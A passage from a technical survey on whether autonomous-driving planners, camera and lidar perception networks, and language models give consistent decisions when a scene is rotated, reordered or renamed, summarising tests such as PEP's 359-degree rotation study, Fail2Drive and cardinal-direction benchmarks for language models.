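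*DRoPE* (Zhao, Ban and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious version of the problem. In its example, three road users have headings of 90, 0 and 270 degrees. The first is 90 degrees anticlockwise from the second, and the second is 90 degrees anticlockwise from the third, so both pairs have the same relative angle. Subtracting the headings gives 90 and −270 degrees, which are the same angle. But rotary position embedding, an encoding borrowed from language models, multiplies the headings by several different factors before comparing them. With a factor of 0.1, the differences become 9 and −27 degrees, which are different angles.

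Zhao and colleagues repair this by using the same factor throughout. The repair covers headings, but differences in position are still measured along the map's axes. In Xu and colleagues' rotation test, a traffic model with the repaired encoding still produced different trajectories.

### Square grids

Su and colleagues' scene-centred model divides the world into a 200 × 200 grid of 2 m cells. Two pedestrians 2.5 m apart on an east–west line always fall into different cells. Rotating the scene by 45 degrees can put them in the same cell, because a cell's diagonal is 2.83 m.

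The outer edge of the grid causes a similar problem. From its centre, the grid extends 200 m along each axis but 283 m towards each corner. A vehicle 250 m to the north-east is inside the grid, and rotating the scene by 45 degrees moves it outside.

Quarter turns about the centre hide both effects because they map the grid onto itself. In *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping* (2025), a robot-grasping network built for quarter-turn symmetry was accurate to within rounding error at 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but not at the angles in between.

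Square limits on a planner's actions have the same effect. If the planner may choose any acceleration between −1 and 1 along x and along y, it can reach 1 along an axis and 1.41 along a diagonal. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) replaced such a square with a disc in a task of controlling a block's angle. With the disc, an equivariant model's error was 7.28 degrees in every orientation. An ordinary network's error was 20.41 degrees in the orientation used for training, 17.90 after a 90-degree turn and 24.75 after a 150-degree turn. Because both models used the same symmetric planner, the variation must come from the ordinary network.

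### Rounding far from the origin

Neural networks commonly use single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. For a coordinate near 100 m, neighbouring values are less than 0.01 mm apart. But some map grids measure northing from the equator, which puts Boston at about 4.7 million metres. At that size, neighbouring values are half a metre apart, so rounding can shift a car's recorded position by up to 25 cm, as much as the clearance between the two cars in the example.

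Speeds calculated from these positions are even less accurate. A car travelling north at 2 m/s moves 0.2 m in a tenth of a second, but its stored positions differ by either 0 or 0.5 m, so the calculated speed is 0 or 5 m/s.

This rounding also differs by direction. If the eastward coordinate is only about 330,000 m, its neighbouring values are 3 cm apart, so the software records east–west positions 16 times more finely than north–south ones. Rotating the map by 90 degrees about its origin makes north–south the finer direction.

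Moving the origin close to the vehicle avoids the problem. Xu and colleagues say they do this for numerical stability, even though their model is equivariant and could in theory use any frame. A tester should rotate each scene about a point inside it, unless the purpose is to test large coordinates.

### Limits on the number of objects

Many networks have a fixed number of input rows. To match that number, the software usually drops vehicles when there are too many and adds imaginary distant ones when there are too few, as Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving*.

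Suppose a planner accepts only the nearest other vehicle, and the example includes a stationary car at (−15, 0). That car and the approaching one are both exactly 25 m from the ego vehicle. If the software breaks ties by list order, the planner receives whichever car is listed first, yielding if it is the approaching car and proceeding if it is the stationary one. Rotating the scene can also change the decision, even if the list order stays the same, because rounding may make one distance slightly larger than the other.

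Real models have higher limits. Wagner and colleagues' model takes 48 other road users and the 128 nearest map lines for each road user it predicts, so the limits matter mainly in busy scenes. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing even seemingly irrelevant road users dramatically changed a model's predictions.

Order can matter even when every vehicle fits in the list, because a plain network applies different weights to each row. Five vehicles can be listed in 120 orders, all describing the same traffic. Leng and colleagues call a policy permutation sensitive if at least two orders produce different outputs. One shuffle that changes the output is enough to prove sensitivity, but a few that leave it unchanged don't rule it out.

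Sorting the vehicles by a fixed rule makes the planner pass every shuffle test, provided that the rule leaves no ties, but it can make the network's input jump when a vehicle moves slightly. Duan and colleagues give an example with two vehicles, described by the pairs (j, 2) and (1, 5) and sorted by the first number. When j rises from just below 1 to just above it, the input changes from (1, 2, 1, 5) to (1, 5, 1, 2), although one car has only edged past the other on the road. A tester has to move a vehicle slightly to find this fault, because shuffling the list won't reveal it.

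Duan and colleagues replaced the sorted list with a sum of vehicle encodings, which doesn't depend on the order of the vehicles, and policy learning error fell by 62.2 per cent. In Leng and colleagues' simulated intersections, the average collision rate fell from 15.2 to 4.3 per cent when an attention network replaced a plain one. Attention also lets a network weigh the vehicles against each other, so removing the dependence on order may explain only part of the improvement. Neither result is a flip rate, so they don't measure how often reordering the vehicles changes a decision.

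### Turning PEP's inputs through 359 degrees

Hagedorn and colleagues ran a rotation test on PEP, the planner they developed at Bosch. PEP takes as input every vehicle's positions over the last 1.5 seconds and the ego vehicle's route, but no map. It predicts six possible futures for all vehicles over the next three seconds and selects one as the ego vehicle's plan. The team trained it on 471 nuScenes scenes and tested it on 136.

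Many of PEP's layers calculate weighted sums of positions, using the same weights for x and y. For example, a layer could multiply the latest position by 2 and subtract the one before it. If the ego vehicle moves from (0, −21) to (0, −20), the result is (0, −19). After the quarter turn, the positions are (21, 0) and (20, 0), and the result is (19, 0), which is where the same turn takes (0, −19).

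To handle shifts, PEP subtracts the mean position of all vehicles before applying the weights and adds it back afterwards. Without this step, if the weights were 2 and 1, moving the scene by 100 m would move the result by 300 m.

Hagedorn and colleagues tested rotation by turning the input tracks and the route in 1-degree steps from 1 to 359 degrees. They turned each resulting plan back by the same angle and measured its distance from the plan for the unturned scene. An equivariant planner should give a distance of zero at every angle. They report that PEP's distance stayed around zero apart from negligible numerical effects, and that adding random shifts gave the same result.

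The comparison planner was AD-MLP, a small network that plans from the ego vehicle's recorded motion without detecting other road users. Its plans changed as the input was rotated. A graph shows the results for both planners, but the text gives no distances in metres.

AD-MLP's training data was already centred on the ego vehicle, so rotating its input produced headings absent from that data. In a car, converting the scene into the ego vehicle's frame would cancel a scene rotation before the network ran. The comparison therefore shows that the network itself isn't equivariant, but not that a car using AD-MLP would drive differently when heading west.

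Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that measurement errors could also rotate the input. A one-degree error in the ego vehicle's heading shifts a point 50 m ahead of it sideways by 0.87 m, so sensitivity to small angles matters in practice. An error of 180 degrees is much less likely.

### What the ablation removed

An ablation removes part of a model to measure how much that part contributes. The distances below are between the planned path and the path the human driver took, in open-loop tests.

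| Version of PEP | Distance after 3 s | Average distance | Collision rate after 3 s | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.32 m | 0.28 m | 0.43% | 0.37% |
| Without training to predict other vehicles | 0.35 m | 0.31 m | 0.48% | 0.42% |
| Without the route | 1.71 m | 1.46 m | 1.40% | 0.85% |
| Without equivariance | 2.81 m | 2.24 m | 1.73% | 1.23% |
| Without all three | 4.94 m | 2.88 m | 1.33% | 1.79% |

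To test PEP without equivariance, Hagedorn and colleagues removed the centring of positions, the step that subtracts the mean and adds it back when the model first reads its input. This made the distance after three seconds almost nine times larger. Without centring, weighted sums still turn correctly about the map's origin, but they no longer shift correctly. The increase therefore shows how much worse PEP performs when its output depends on where the scene lies on the map, and gives little information about the effect of compass direction.

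The version without all three parts had a lower collision rate after three seconds than the version without equivariance, though it planned much worse paths. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this to behaviour such as stopping or leaving the road, which avoids other cars but is not good driving.

### Does PEP choose the same path after a turn?

When a planner scores several candidate paths and executes the best one, a tiny change in a score can reverse its decision if the top scores are close. If "proceed" scores 0.501 and "yield" scores 0.500, lowering the first score by 0.002 changes the manoeuvre, but the same change has no effect if the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Software often resolves an exact tie by taking the first candidate in the list, so the order of the candidates can again determine the manoeuvre.

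PEP's scoring rule is a larger problem because it depends on compass direction. For each candidate, the model predicts one extra point beyond the end of the three-second path. According to the published formula, the candidate's score is the mean of that point's coordinates, (x + y)/2, and the highest score wins. The point turns with the scene, but the formula always gives higher scores to points further north-east, so rotating the scene can change which candidate wins.

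Take two candidates whose extra points are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and turn the scene by 180 degrees about the origin:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original point | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | |
| Original score | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Turned point | (−3, −1) | (−1, −2) | |
| Turned score | −2 | −1.5 | B |

The ranking doesn't survive. Both candidate paths have turned correctly, but the planner now selects the other one. For a turn of α, A's score minus B's is

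(cos α + 3 sin α) / 2

This is negative from about 162 to 341 degrees, so B wins at 180 of the 359 angles in the test. For any two candidates with different scores, half of all possible turns reverse their order. With six candidates, a 180-degree turn reverses the entire ranking, so the planner executes the path that originally ranked last. Shifting the scene does not change the ranking because it adds the same amount to every score.

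This is hard to reconcile with distances near zero at every angle. If A proceeds through the example crossing at 10 m/s and B stops after 15 m, the two paths end 15 m apart after three seconds, so a switch between them would be obvious in the graph.

Several explanations are possible. The six candidates may have been almost identical in the test scenes, so switching among them made little difference. The code may score candidates differently from the published formula, whose notation is ambiguous because the paper uses C for both the coordinates it averages and 64 feature channels. Or the test may have compared the same numbered candidate at each angle instead of selecting again. Recording which candidate PEP selects at each angle would settle the question. Until someone does that, Hagedorn and colleagues' argument supports equivariance for the candidate paths, but not for the choice among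 them.

### How a small difference grows in closed loop

A small difference affects only one plan in an open-loop test, but in closed loop it can carry over to later plans, because the vehicle carries out the start of each plan and the next one begins from wherever the vehicle has ended up. If the planner replans ten times a second and each cycle increases the gap between two runs by 10 per cent, a gap of 1 cm becomes 17 cm after three seconds and 1.2 m after five. If each cycle shrinks the gap by 10 per cent instead, it is below 0.1 mm after five seconds.

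*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the errors of a policy trained to copy an expert can grow exponentially with time, even when the system it controls is stable. The growth comes from feedback between the imperfect policy and the system.

A reversed decision makes the runs diverge faster. If the ego vehicle in the example continues at 10 m/s in one run and brakes at 5 m/s² in the other, its positions in the two runs differ by 2.5 m after one second and 10 m after two. By then, other road users may also have responded differently.

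The rest of the system can reduce or amplify the difference. *Closing the Loop* (2025) paired several motion predictors with different planners. With one planner, driving in simulation remained robust up to an average prediction error of 1.3 m. In another example, the predictions jumped between behaviours and the planner followed them, which made the driving jerky. The predictor that ranked fifth in open-loop tests performed best in closed loop.

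Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* that even a path with a small displacement error can stall the vehicle or steer it into a conflict. They left a learned planner called VAD unchanged and added a controller that rejects paths passing too close to predicted traffic. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. A planner's flip rate may therefore change even if engineers alter only the software that runs after it.

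### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated PEP's rotation test on a current driving planner and published the distances. The closest result is still Xu and colleagues' closed-loop comparison of traffic models, which also gives no distances.

*Plan-R1* (2025) tests a different disturbance by adding random noise to the ego vehicle's state and measuring how well a frozen model predicts the surrounding traffic. For realistic deviations of less than 1 m, the average prediction error rises by only 0.11 m and the error at the end of the path by 0.34 m. This is encouraging for small localisation errors, but the test doesn't cover rotation of the whole scene.

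*ScheNav* (2026) measured how large turns affect an agent that navigates towards a target object. The agent predicts in its own frame, and the paper converts consecutive predictions to the world frame to compare them. When the agent turned by 90 degrees or more, the direction of movement implied by its decisions flipped in 45.6 per cent of cases. In closed loop, these flips cancelled each other's progress. This differs from a scene rotation test because the agent turned while its surroundings stayed still, which changed its view. But a car's frame also turns by about 90 degrees when it turns at an ordinary junction, so a planner that passes a scene rotation test could still change its decision halfway through the corner.

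## Finding where direction enters camera and lidar perception

A planner that works from object lists depends on coordinates that other software has already calculated. Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, record the scene from the vehicle's position and angle. If the vehicle and everything around it turn together, the camera images and lidar distances stay the same, apart from changes in light and weather.

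Perception software that uses only these measurements receives the same input in both runs of a scene rotation test, so its outputs will match to within the noise floor even if the software is poor. Compass direction can change the output only if it reaches the software by another route.

| Route | How direction enters | Does scene rotation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Global map | The software supplies the map with north at the top instead of turning it to match the vehicle | Yes |
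| Satellite positioning | A network receives eastward and northward coordinates | Yes |
| Compass heading | A network receives the vehicle's heading as a number | Yes |
| The vehicle's own angle to the road | Objects and lanes appear at new angles in the sensor data | No, because scene rotation keeps this angle the same |

### Building a bird's-eye-view grid

Many camera systems combine their images into a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the vehicle. Each cell holds a list of numbers, known as features, that describe what is there. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, build such a grid from any number of cameras. For each pixel, a network predicts a feature vector c and a probability α_d for each possible depth d, from 4 to 45 m in steps of 1 m. The software then places features at every depth, scaled by the probability:

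c_d = α_d c

If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to 25 m and 0.3 to 26 m, the software places 0.7c at the first depth and 0.3c at the second. It uses the camera's calibration to convert these points to the vehicle's frame, then adds the features that fall in the same cell. The grid has 200 × 200 cells of 0.5 m, so it extends 50 m in each direction from its centre. In the two-car example, features from the other car belong about 40 cells ahead of the centre and 30 cells to the right.

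Philion and Fidler intend that rotating the axes of the vehicle frame will rotate the output to match. The placement step does this, apart from rounding to the nearest cell. But a convolutional network then processes the grid by applying the same small block of weights at every cell. The block can have different weights for the cell in front and the cell to the left, so rotating the input generally changes more than the output's orientation. The complete network has this symmetry only as far as it learned it in training.

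### A compass heading inside a camera system

BEVFormer, another widely used network for building these grids, also takes in ego status, which is data about the vehicle's own motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) points out that two planning networks, UniAD and VAD, inherit this input because they use BEVFormer. Removing ego status from the grid-building stage made their planning markedly worse but hardly affected BEVFormer's perception. Ego status includes more than heading, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

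A software bug provides more specific evidence. In *can_bus input of quaternion mistakenly get all 4 number as same number*, posted on GitHub, yjmade (2024) described connecting UniAD to a simulator. At first, the model couldn't produce correct turning paths, whatever rotation data the simulator supplied. The cause was in the code that loads the training data, which should have supplied the vehicle's rotation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers (w, x, y, z), but supplied w four times. UniAD drove correctly in the simulator only when it received the same faulty input.

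nuScenes stores vehicle poses in a global frame with x pointing east and y north, according to deepdatamininglearning's *NuScenes Dataset Tutorial*. On level ground, a vehicle heading θ degrees anticlockwise from east has the quaternion

(cos(θ/2), 0, 0, sin(θ/2))

In the example, the ego vehicle's correct quaternion is (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707) before the quarter turn and (0, 0, 0, 1) after it. With the bug, the network receives 0.707 four times before the turn and 0 four times after it. The faulty values are the same whether the vehicle faces north or south. But yjmade notes that the input contains the heading angle separately, which helped to hide the bug. Open-loop tests did not reveal it because they used the same faulty loader as training.

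A system with this input could therefore fail a scene rotation test even if every image were identical. yjmade didn't run such a test, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would be easy to measure on recorded data by keeping the images and rotating every stored position, heading and map, including those for earlier frames.

### When the vehicle turns and the world stays still

On an ordinary bend, the vehicle turns while its surroundings stay fixed. Suppose a parked car is 20 m straight ahead and the ego vehicle turns 10 degrees to the left on the spot. The parked car is now 19.7 m ahead and 3.5 m to the right, so its features should move about seven cells to the right in the grid.

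Let P be the map position of a fixed point and E the vehicle's pose, meaning its position and heading on the map. The point's position in the grid is

p = E⁻¹P

If only the vehicle moves, E changes and so does p. If a transformation T turns the whole world, including the vehicle, the new position is (TE)⁻¹TP = E⁻¹P, so p stays the same. A scene rotation test therefore can't show whether features move correctly as the vehicle turns.

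Deng, Ikehata and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Image Encoders to Generate Bird's-Eye View Representations for Autonomous Driving Tasks*, found that features often don't move correctly. BEVFormer's grids contained streaks radiating from the vehicle, which blurred the surroundings. They added a training penalty to UniAD that compares the grid F at two consecutive times:

L = Σ ‖F_before(p) − F_after(p′)‖²

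Here p and p′ are the grid positions of the same physical point before and after the vehicle moves, and the sum covers the area that appears in both grids. For moving road users, the calculation also includes their own motion. A grid with the same features everywhere would have no penalty, so the usual tracking and mapping objectives are still needed.

| Tracking measure on nuScenes | UniAD | UniAD with the penalty |
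|---|---|---|
| Times a road user's ID switched | 768 | 720 |
| Times a track was interrupted | 1,146 | 998 |
| Average time to start a track | 1.72 s | 1.60 s |
| Longest gap in a track | 2.59 s | 2.71 s |

Interruptions fell by 13 per cent and ID switches by 6 per cent. The longest gap grew slightly, and Deng and colleagues report marginal declines in the main tracking scores. They give no error bars and didn't measure planning, so it is unknown whether the change improves driving decisions.

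Other designs also account for this movement. *RESBev* (2026), for example, predicts the current grid from the previous one, using the vehicle's relative shift and rotation between the two times. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the relative rotation, so this input contains no information about compass direction.

*AeDet* (Feng, Jie and colleagues, 2022) tested a larger change in the vehicle's angle. It simulated a 60-degree clockwise turn by moving each of the six nuScenes images to the next camera position, so that the front image became the front-left one. The detector BEVDepth dropped from 44.2 to 39.6 per cent on the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them.

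BEVDepth still found almost as many objects, and its average precision fell only from 33.0 to 32.2 per cent. Its estimates of direction and speed worsened more, with average orientation error rising from 31 to 40 degrees and velocity error from 0.49 to 0.72 m/s. A planner needs both estimates to judge who will reach a crossing first, but this experiment tested only detection.

The cameras differ in position and focal length, so moving the images only approximates a real turn. Some of BEVDepth's loss may come from that mismatch, because its depth estimates use each camera's focal length.

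Feng and colleagues' detector scored 47.3 per cent before the simulated turn and 47.1 after it. It rotates each block of convolution weights to line up with the direction from the vehicle to the cell, and predicts each object's heading relative to that direction. Making only one of these changes reduced the score on the original images to 31.8 or 41.8 per cent, below BEVDepth's 44.2. If the features rotate but the training targets don't, the network has to produce different outputs for identical features.

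Localisation has a similar problem because a vehicle may return to a place facing another way. *BEVDiffLoc* (2025), which estimates position on a map from lidar, notes that convolutions handle large rotations poorly. It rotates the bird's-eye-view image through several evenly spaced angles and extracts features from each copy. It then rotates the features back and keeps the strongest value at each location. With enough angles, the features rotate with the input.

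### Rotation-equivariant lidar segmentation in 2023

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *4D Panoptic Segmentation as Invariant and Equivariant Field Prediction*, built the effects of rotation into the network itself. The network gives every lidar point a class, such as car or road, and gives each object an ID that persists over time. When the scan rotates, a point's class should stay the same, while the arrow from the point to the centre of its object should rotate with the scan.

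Their network computes a set of features at each of several evenly spaced rotations, for example 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Turning the scan by 90 degrees moves each set to the next position. To predict a class, the network averages the sets, which removes the effect of the turn. To predict an arrow, it selects the rotation closest to the arrow's direction, makes the prediction in that frame and rotates the result back to the original frame.

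Treating the arrows as invariant would discard the direction they point in. When Zhu and colleagues did this by averaging, their score fell from 69.2 to 61.6. The score combines accuracy in assigning classes with accuracy in tracking object identity over time.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Rotation-equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI, test set | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| nuScenes, validation set | 60.5 | 67.3 |

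Zhu and colleagues' network ranked first on the SemanticKITTI leaderboard when they submitted it. Earlier equivariant lidar networks needed two to four times the memory of ordinary ones, which Zhu and colleagues avoided by using fewer features per rotation. Using four rotations with the same total number of features raised the validation score from 67.1 to 69.8 and the speed from 0.73 to 1.27 frames per second. An ordinary network with the same method of predicting arrows scored 66.8, so the gain came from the equivariant features.

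These are accuracy scores, and the experiments didn't compare the output for a scan with the output for a rotated copy. The built-in symmetry also covers only the chosen rotations, and training on rotated scans is meant to cover the rest. With four rotations, testing with a quarter turn can miss the remaining error, as it does with square grids.

To estimate object orientation more accurately, *Group Equivariant BEV for 3D Object Detection* (Liu, 2023) applied the same principle to a bird's-eye-view grid that combines several sensors. The average orientation error on nuScenes was 0.325 radians, or about 19 degrees.

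### Parked cars at unusual angles in Fail2Drive

Training can also teach a network to expect objects at particular angles to the road. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) found this in complete driving models running in closed loop in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other introduces a specific change while keeping the location and traffic the same. The 17 classes of change include unfamiliar obstacles, animals crossing the road and cars parked at odd angles.

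They ran seven learned models with three random seeds each. The success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the changed routes. The table covers the four models that drove reliably on the standard routes, using the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate. Its last two columns give relative changes for two groups of routes.

| Model | Input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Steering around altered obstacles | Ignoring irrelevant objects |
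|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | −27.1% | +4.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | −32.2% | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | −30.6% | −2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | −44.4% | −13.7% |

The changed routes were still drivable. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data scored 94.6 on them, against 96.3 on the standard routes.

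In the parking test, CARLA's standard car models are parked at unusual angles and partly block the lane. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often predicted the simulator's default parked-car orientation regardless of the real one, even though TransFuser++ had lidar as well as camera data. CARLA's standard scenario always places the parked vehicle the same way, so a network can do well in training without learning to measure the angle.

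This test rotates one object and leaves the rest of the scene fixed, so the correct path may change. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide extends 0.9 m to either side of its centre when parallel to the road, but 2.25 m when perpendicular to it. A detector that still predicts the parallel orientation underestimates the car's extent on each side by 1.35 m.

TransFuser++ still sometimes avoided the car despite getting its orientation wrong. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't report how often either model made this error or give a separate driving score for the parking test. The 27 and 31 per cent drops for steering around altered obstacles also cover tests with unfamiliar objects and rearranged construction sites.

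The finding shows that a learned expectation about orientation can override what the sensors record. This expectation concerns a car's angle to the road, so the finding does not show whether the model treats north and east differently. A scene rotation test would miss the fault, because a car parked parallel to the road stays parallel when the whole scene turns. The evidence comes only from a simulator, where parked cars vary less than on real streets.

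The routes with irrelevant objects come closer to testing invariance, because the vehicle should drive normally past a construction site in another lane or people standing on the pavement. PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that didn't block its path. HiP-AD's score rose by 4.1 per cent on these routes, which suggests that changes of a few per cent may be noise.

### Camera order and the reference view

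Whether camera order matters depends on how a system combines the images. Philion and Fidler's system adds each camera's features to the cells of a grid, so the order makes no difference. They compared it with a network that joins the features from all the cameras end to end, in which swapping two cameras can change the output.

When a tester reorders the images, each camera's calibration has to move with its image. The scene is then unchanged, so the result should be too. If the images move but the calibration does not, the software places the front image's contents in another direction. Feng and colleagues did this deliberately to simulate a turn, but it would be a mistake in a test of camera order. Changing the camera names in a language model's text prompt is a separate test.

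Some networks that reconstruct 3D scenes from images also depend on which image comes first, because they use that camera's coordinate frame for the whole scene. *π³* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that doesn't use the first image, or any other, as a reference view. The network predicts the camera poses and the 3D points visible in each image, but it doesn't choose a manoeuvre or plan a path.

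π³ leaves out the markers that identify an image's place in the list and describes the points in each image in that camera's own frame. If T_i and T_j are the poses of two cameras, training compares only their relative pose, T_i⁻¹T_j. Applying the same motion G to both cameras gives

(GT_i)⁻¹(GT_j) = T_i⁻¹T_j

so the choice of global frame cancels out. *Deep Permutation Equivariant Structure from Motion* (2021) had already built a network whose outputs follow the order of the cameras, but it worked from measurements of matching image points instead of whole images.

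Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of image order by putting each image first in turn and measuring the standard deviation of the reconstruction error. They used the DTU dataset of object images and the ETH3D dataset of larger scenes.

| Model | DTU error | DTU standard deviation | ETH3D error | ETH3D standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 3.340 | 0.578 | 0.832 | 0.182 |
| FLARE | 2.541 | 0.720 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
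| VGGT | 1.338 | 0.033 | 0.280 | 0.049 |
| π³ | 1.198 | 0.003 | 0.194 | 0.000 |

VGGT's standard deviation is about 2 per cent of its error on DTU but 18 per cent on ETH3D, so a test on one kind of scene can understate the dependence on order. With six cameras, putting each image first also tests only 6 of the 720 possible orders.

A car's software normally lists its cameras in a fixed order, so a network that depends on the reference view would usually use the same one on every drive. The dependence would matter if engineers changed the list or a camera failed and dropped out of it. A test for camera failure should compare different orders of the remaining cameras, because losing an image also removes information, which can justify a different decision.

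## Finding where names enter decisions made by language models

Some driving systems pass the scene to a language model or vision-language model, which chooses or explains a manoeuvre. The model receives the scene only as text or images, so arbitrary names become part of its input. A compass word, vehicle number, camera name or answer letter can then affect the decision, just as a distance or speed can.

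### How a road scene becomes a prompt

A text-only model receives the object list written out as sentences or coordinates. Here is the two-car crossing in both orientations, with the words that change in italics:

| Original scene | Turned scene |
|---|---|
| You are driving *north* at 10 m/s, 20 m *south* of a crossing. Vehicle 7 is 15 m *east* of the crossing, driving *west* at 5 m/s. Traffic from the right has priority. | You are driving *west* at 10 m/s, 20 m *east* of a crossing. Vehicle 7 is 15 m *north* of the crossing, driving *south* at 5 m/s. Traffic from the right has priority. |

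The two versions differ in only four words, which give the position and heading of the ego vehicle and the other car. In both, the other car comes from the right, so the ego vehicle has to yield. To work that out, the model has to treat east as the right-hand side for a driver heading north, and north as the right-hand side for a driver heading west.

Rotating the scene would also change any map coordinates in a prompt, but a prompt written in the ego vehicle's own frame would be identical in both orientations. Any difference between the answers would then be noise.

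Vision-language models also receive camera images. The full prompts in *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (June 2026), by Wang, Choi and colleagues, identify each image by its camera's name, such as CAM_FRONT_LEFT. The name comes before the image when the model runs on a company's servers. When a model runs locally, the prompt lists the camera names first, and the images follow in the same order. Multiple-choice questions also list answer identifiers, and the model must reply with one of them.

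### Compass directions in text

In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (July 2025), Cohn and Blackwell put 5,760 questions to 28 language models. A typical question describes someone walking south along the east shore of a lake and asks for the direction of the lake, which is west. Six templates cover lakes, a park, a road and islands, and each appears with eight directions, two possible second directions, ten ways of travelling and six grammatical subjects.

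The best model, OpenAI's o1, answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, and the worst, OLMo 2, answered 16 per cent. Guessing among eight directions would give 12.5 per cent. The road template was by far the hardest. It describes someone travelling east along the south side of an east–west road and asks in which direction the road is. The last column below is calculated from the other two, since each template supplies a sixth of the questions.

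| Model | All questions | Road questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (tested 2025) | 92% | 55% | about 99% |
| GPT-4.5 preview (tested 2025) | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (tested 2024) | 60% | 41% | about 63% |

On 91 per cent of the road questions, GPT-4.5's answer was 90 degrees off and pointed along the road. That answer is defensible, because "in which direction is the road?" can mean which way it runs. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge that the wording could be better but doubt that it explains the whole drop. They also suspect that GPT-4.5 was trained on their benchmark, since it got everything else right.

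The most common error was 90 degrees for 11 models and 180 degrees for five. At a crossing, a 180-degree error moves a car from the right to the left, which reverses who has priority, while a 90-degree error puts the car ahead of or behind the ego vehicle.

Cohn and Blackwell's results allow a rough estimate of how often turning a scene changes whether a model answers correctly, although they didn't score turned questions in pairs. Their questions cover all eight directions equally, so each scene also appears turned by multiples of 45 degrees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.5 per cent for south-east and 61.4 per cent for north. If each north question were paired with its copy turned to south-east, the model would get exactly one of the two right in at least 21 per cent of pairs. The true share could be much higher, because any pairs where it got only the north question right would narrow the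 gap between the two scores.

Accuracy also varied with the mode of travel and the grammatical subject, though neither affects the geometry. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst with unicycling, racing and driving. All these scores come from a prompt that told the models to reply with the answer alone. That instruction prevents models without built-in reasoning from working through the steps, and Cohn and Blackwell now advise against it.

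### Small models that repeat the prompt

Models small enough to run in a vehicle start from much lower accuracy. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (November 2026), Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues gave the same 5,760 questions to Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model. It scored 4.38 per cent, well below chance. In 72 per cent of its wrong answers, it repeated a direction from the prompt, usually the first one.

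A rotation test could miss this fault entirely, because answers that are always wrong can still turn with the scene as they should. For example, a model that always repeats the heading answers "south" for someone walking south and "west" for the same scene turned 90 degrees clockwise.

Fine-tuning on about 78 per cent of the questions raised the score on the rest to 100 per cent. Andreakis and colleagues then left parts of the data out of training to find out what the model had learned:

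| Left out of training | Score on the questions left out |
|---|---|
| The ways of travelling "unicycling" and "perambulating" | 100% |
| The subject "She is" | 100% |
| All questions with one particular answer direction | 93.89% |
| All templates except the first lake template | 58.73% |
| All prompts containing "north-east" or "south-west" | 33.33% |

The last row is the most relevant to driving. A model trained this way could answer correctly for a northbound road and fail when the same scene is turned 45 degrees clockwise, because the prompt then contains "north-east". A rotation test would expose this if it included 45-degree turns. The model in the fourth row has a different fault. It had learned only that the lake lies inland of its shore, so it gave the exact opposite of the right answer to every island question.

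With a purpose-built training set, the team reached 100 per cent on the whole benchmark. One of the last errors they removed was an answer that was off by 90 degrees only when someone was unicycling south-east beside a road. Each training run used a single random seed, so the exact scores may vary.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) varied the object instead of the direction. In one question, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the model has to choose where Chicago is now. Another version replaces Chicago with a painting. Turning around changes neither answer, but nearby objects were harder for both people and models. Human accuracy was 64 per cent for compass relations to distant places and 58 per cent for nearby objects. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose errors most resembled human ones, favoured the wrong answer more strongly for nearby objects than for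 distant places.

Other cars are nearby objects, so a prompt that places a van "15 m north" may use compass words at the distance where models handle them worst. Relations such as "in front of" were easier for people and for that model at both distances. But the experiment covers everyday situations, and nobody has repeated it with traffic.

### Left and right inside the image encoder

In a vision-language model, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and gives each a position code for its row and column. The encoder then passes the processed patches to the language model, which gives them a second set of position numbers. The model's information about left and right could therefore come from the picture content, from the encoder's codes, or from the order and numbering of the patches in the language model.

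Cui, Yang and colleagues separated these routes in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (November 2026). They left every pixel in place and mirrored only the encoder's column codes. In an image W patches wide, the patch in column w received the code for column

W − 1 − w

so the leftmost patch carried the code of the rightmost. They then checked whether the model gave the answer it gives for a photograph that really is flipped. The test used 383 questions about whether one object is left or right of another.

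| Model | Same answer as for the flipped image, before the change | After mirroring the encoder's codes | Answers changed by mirroring the language model's position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 2.0% |
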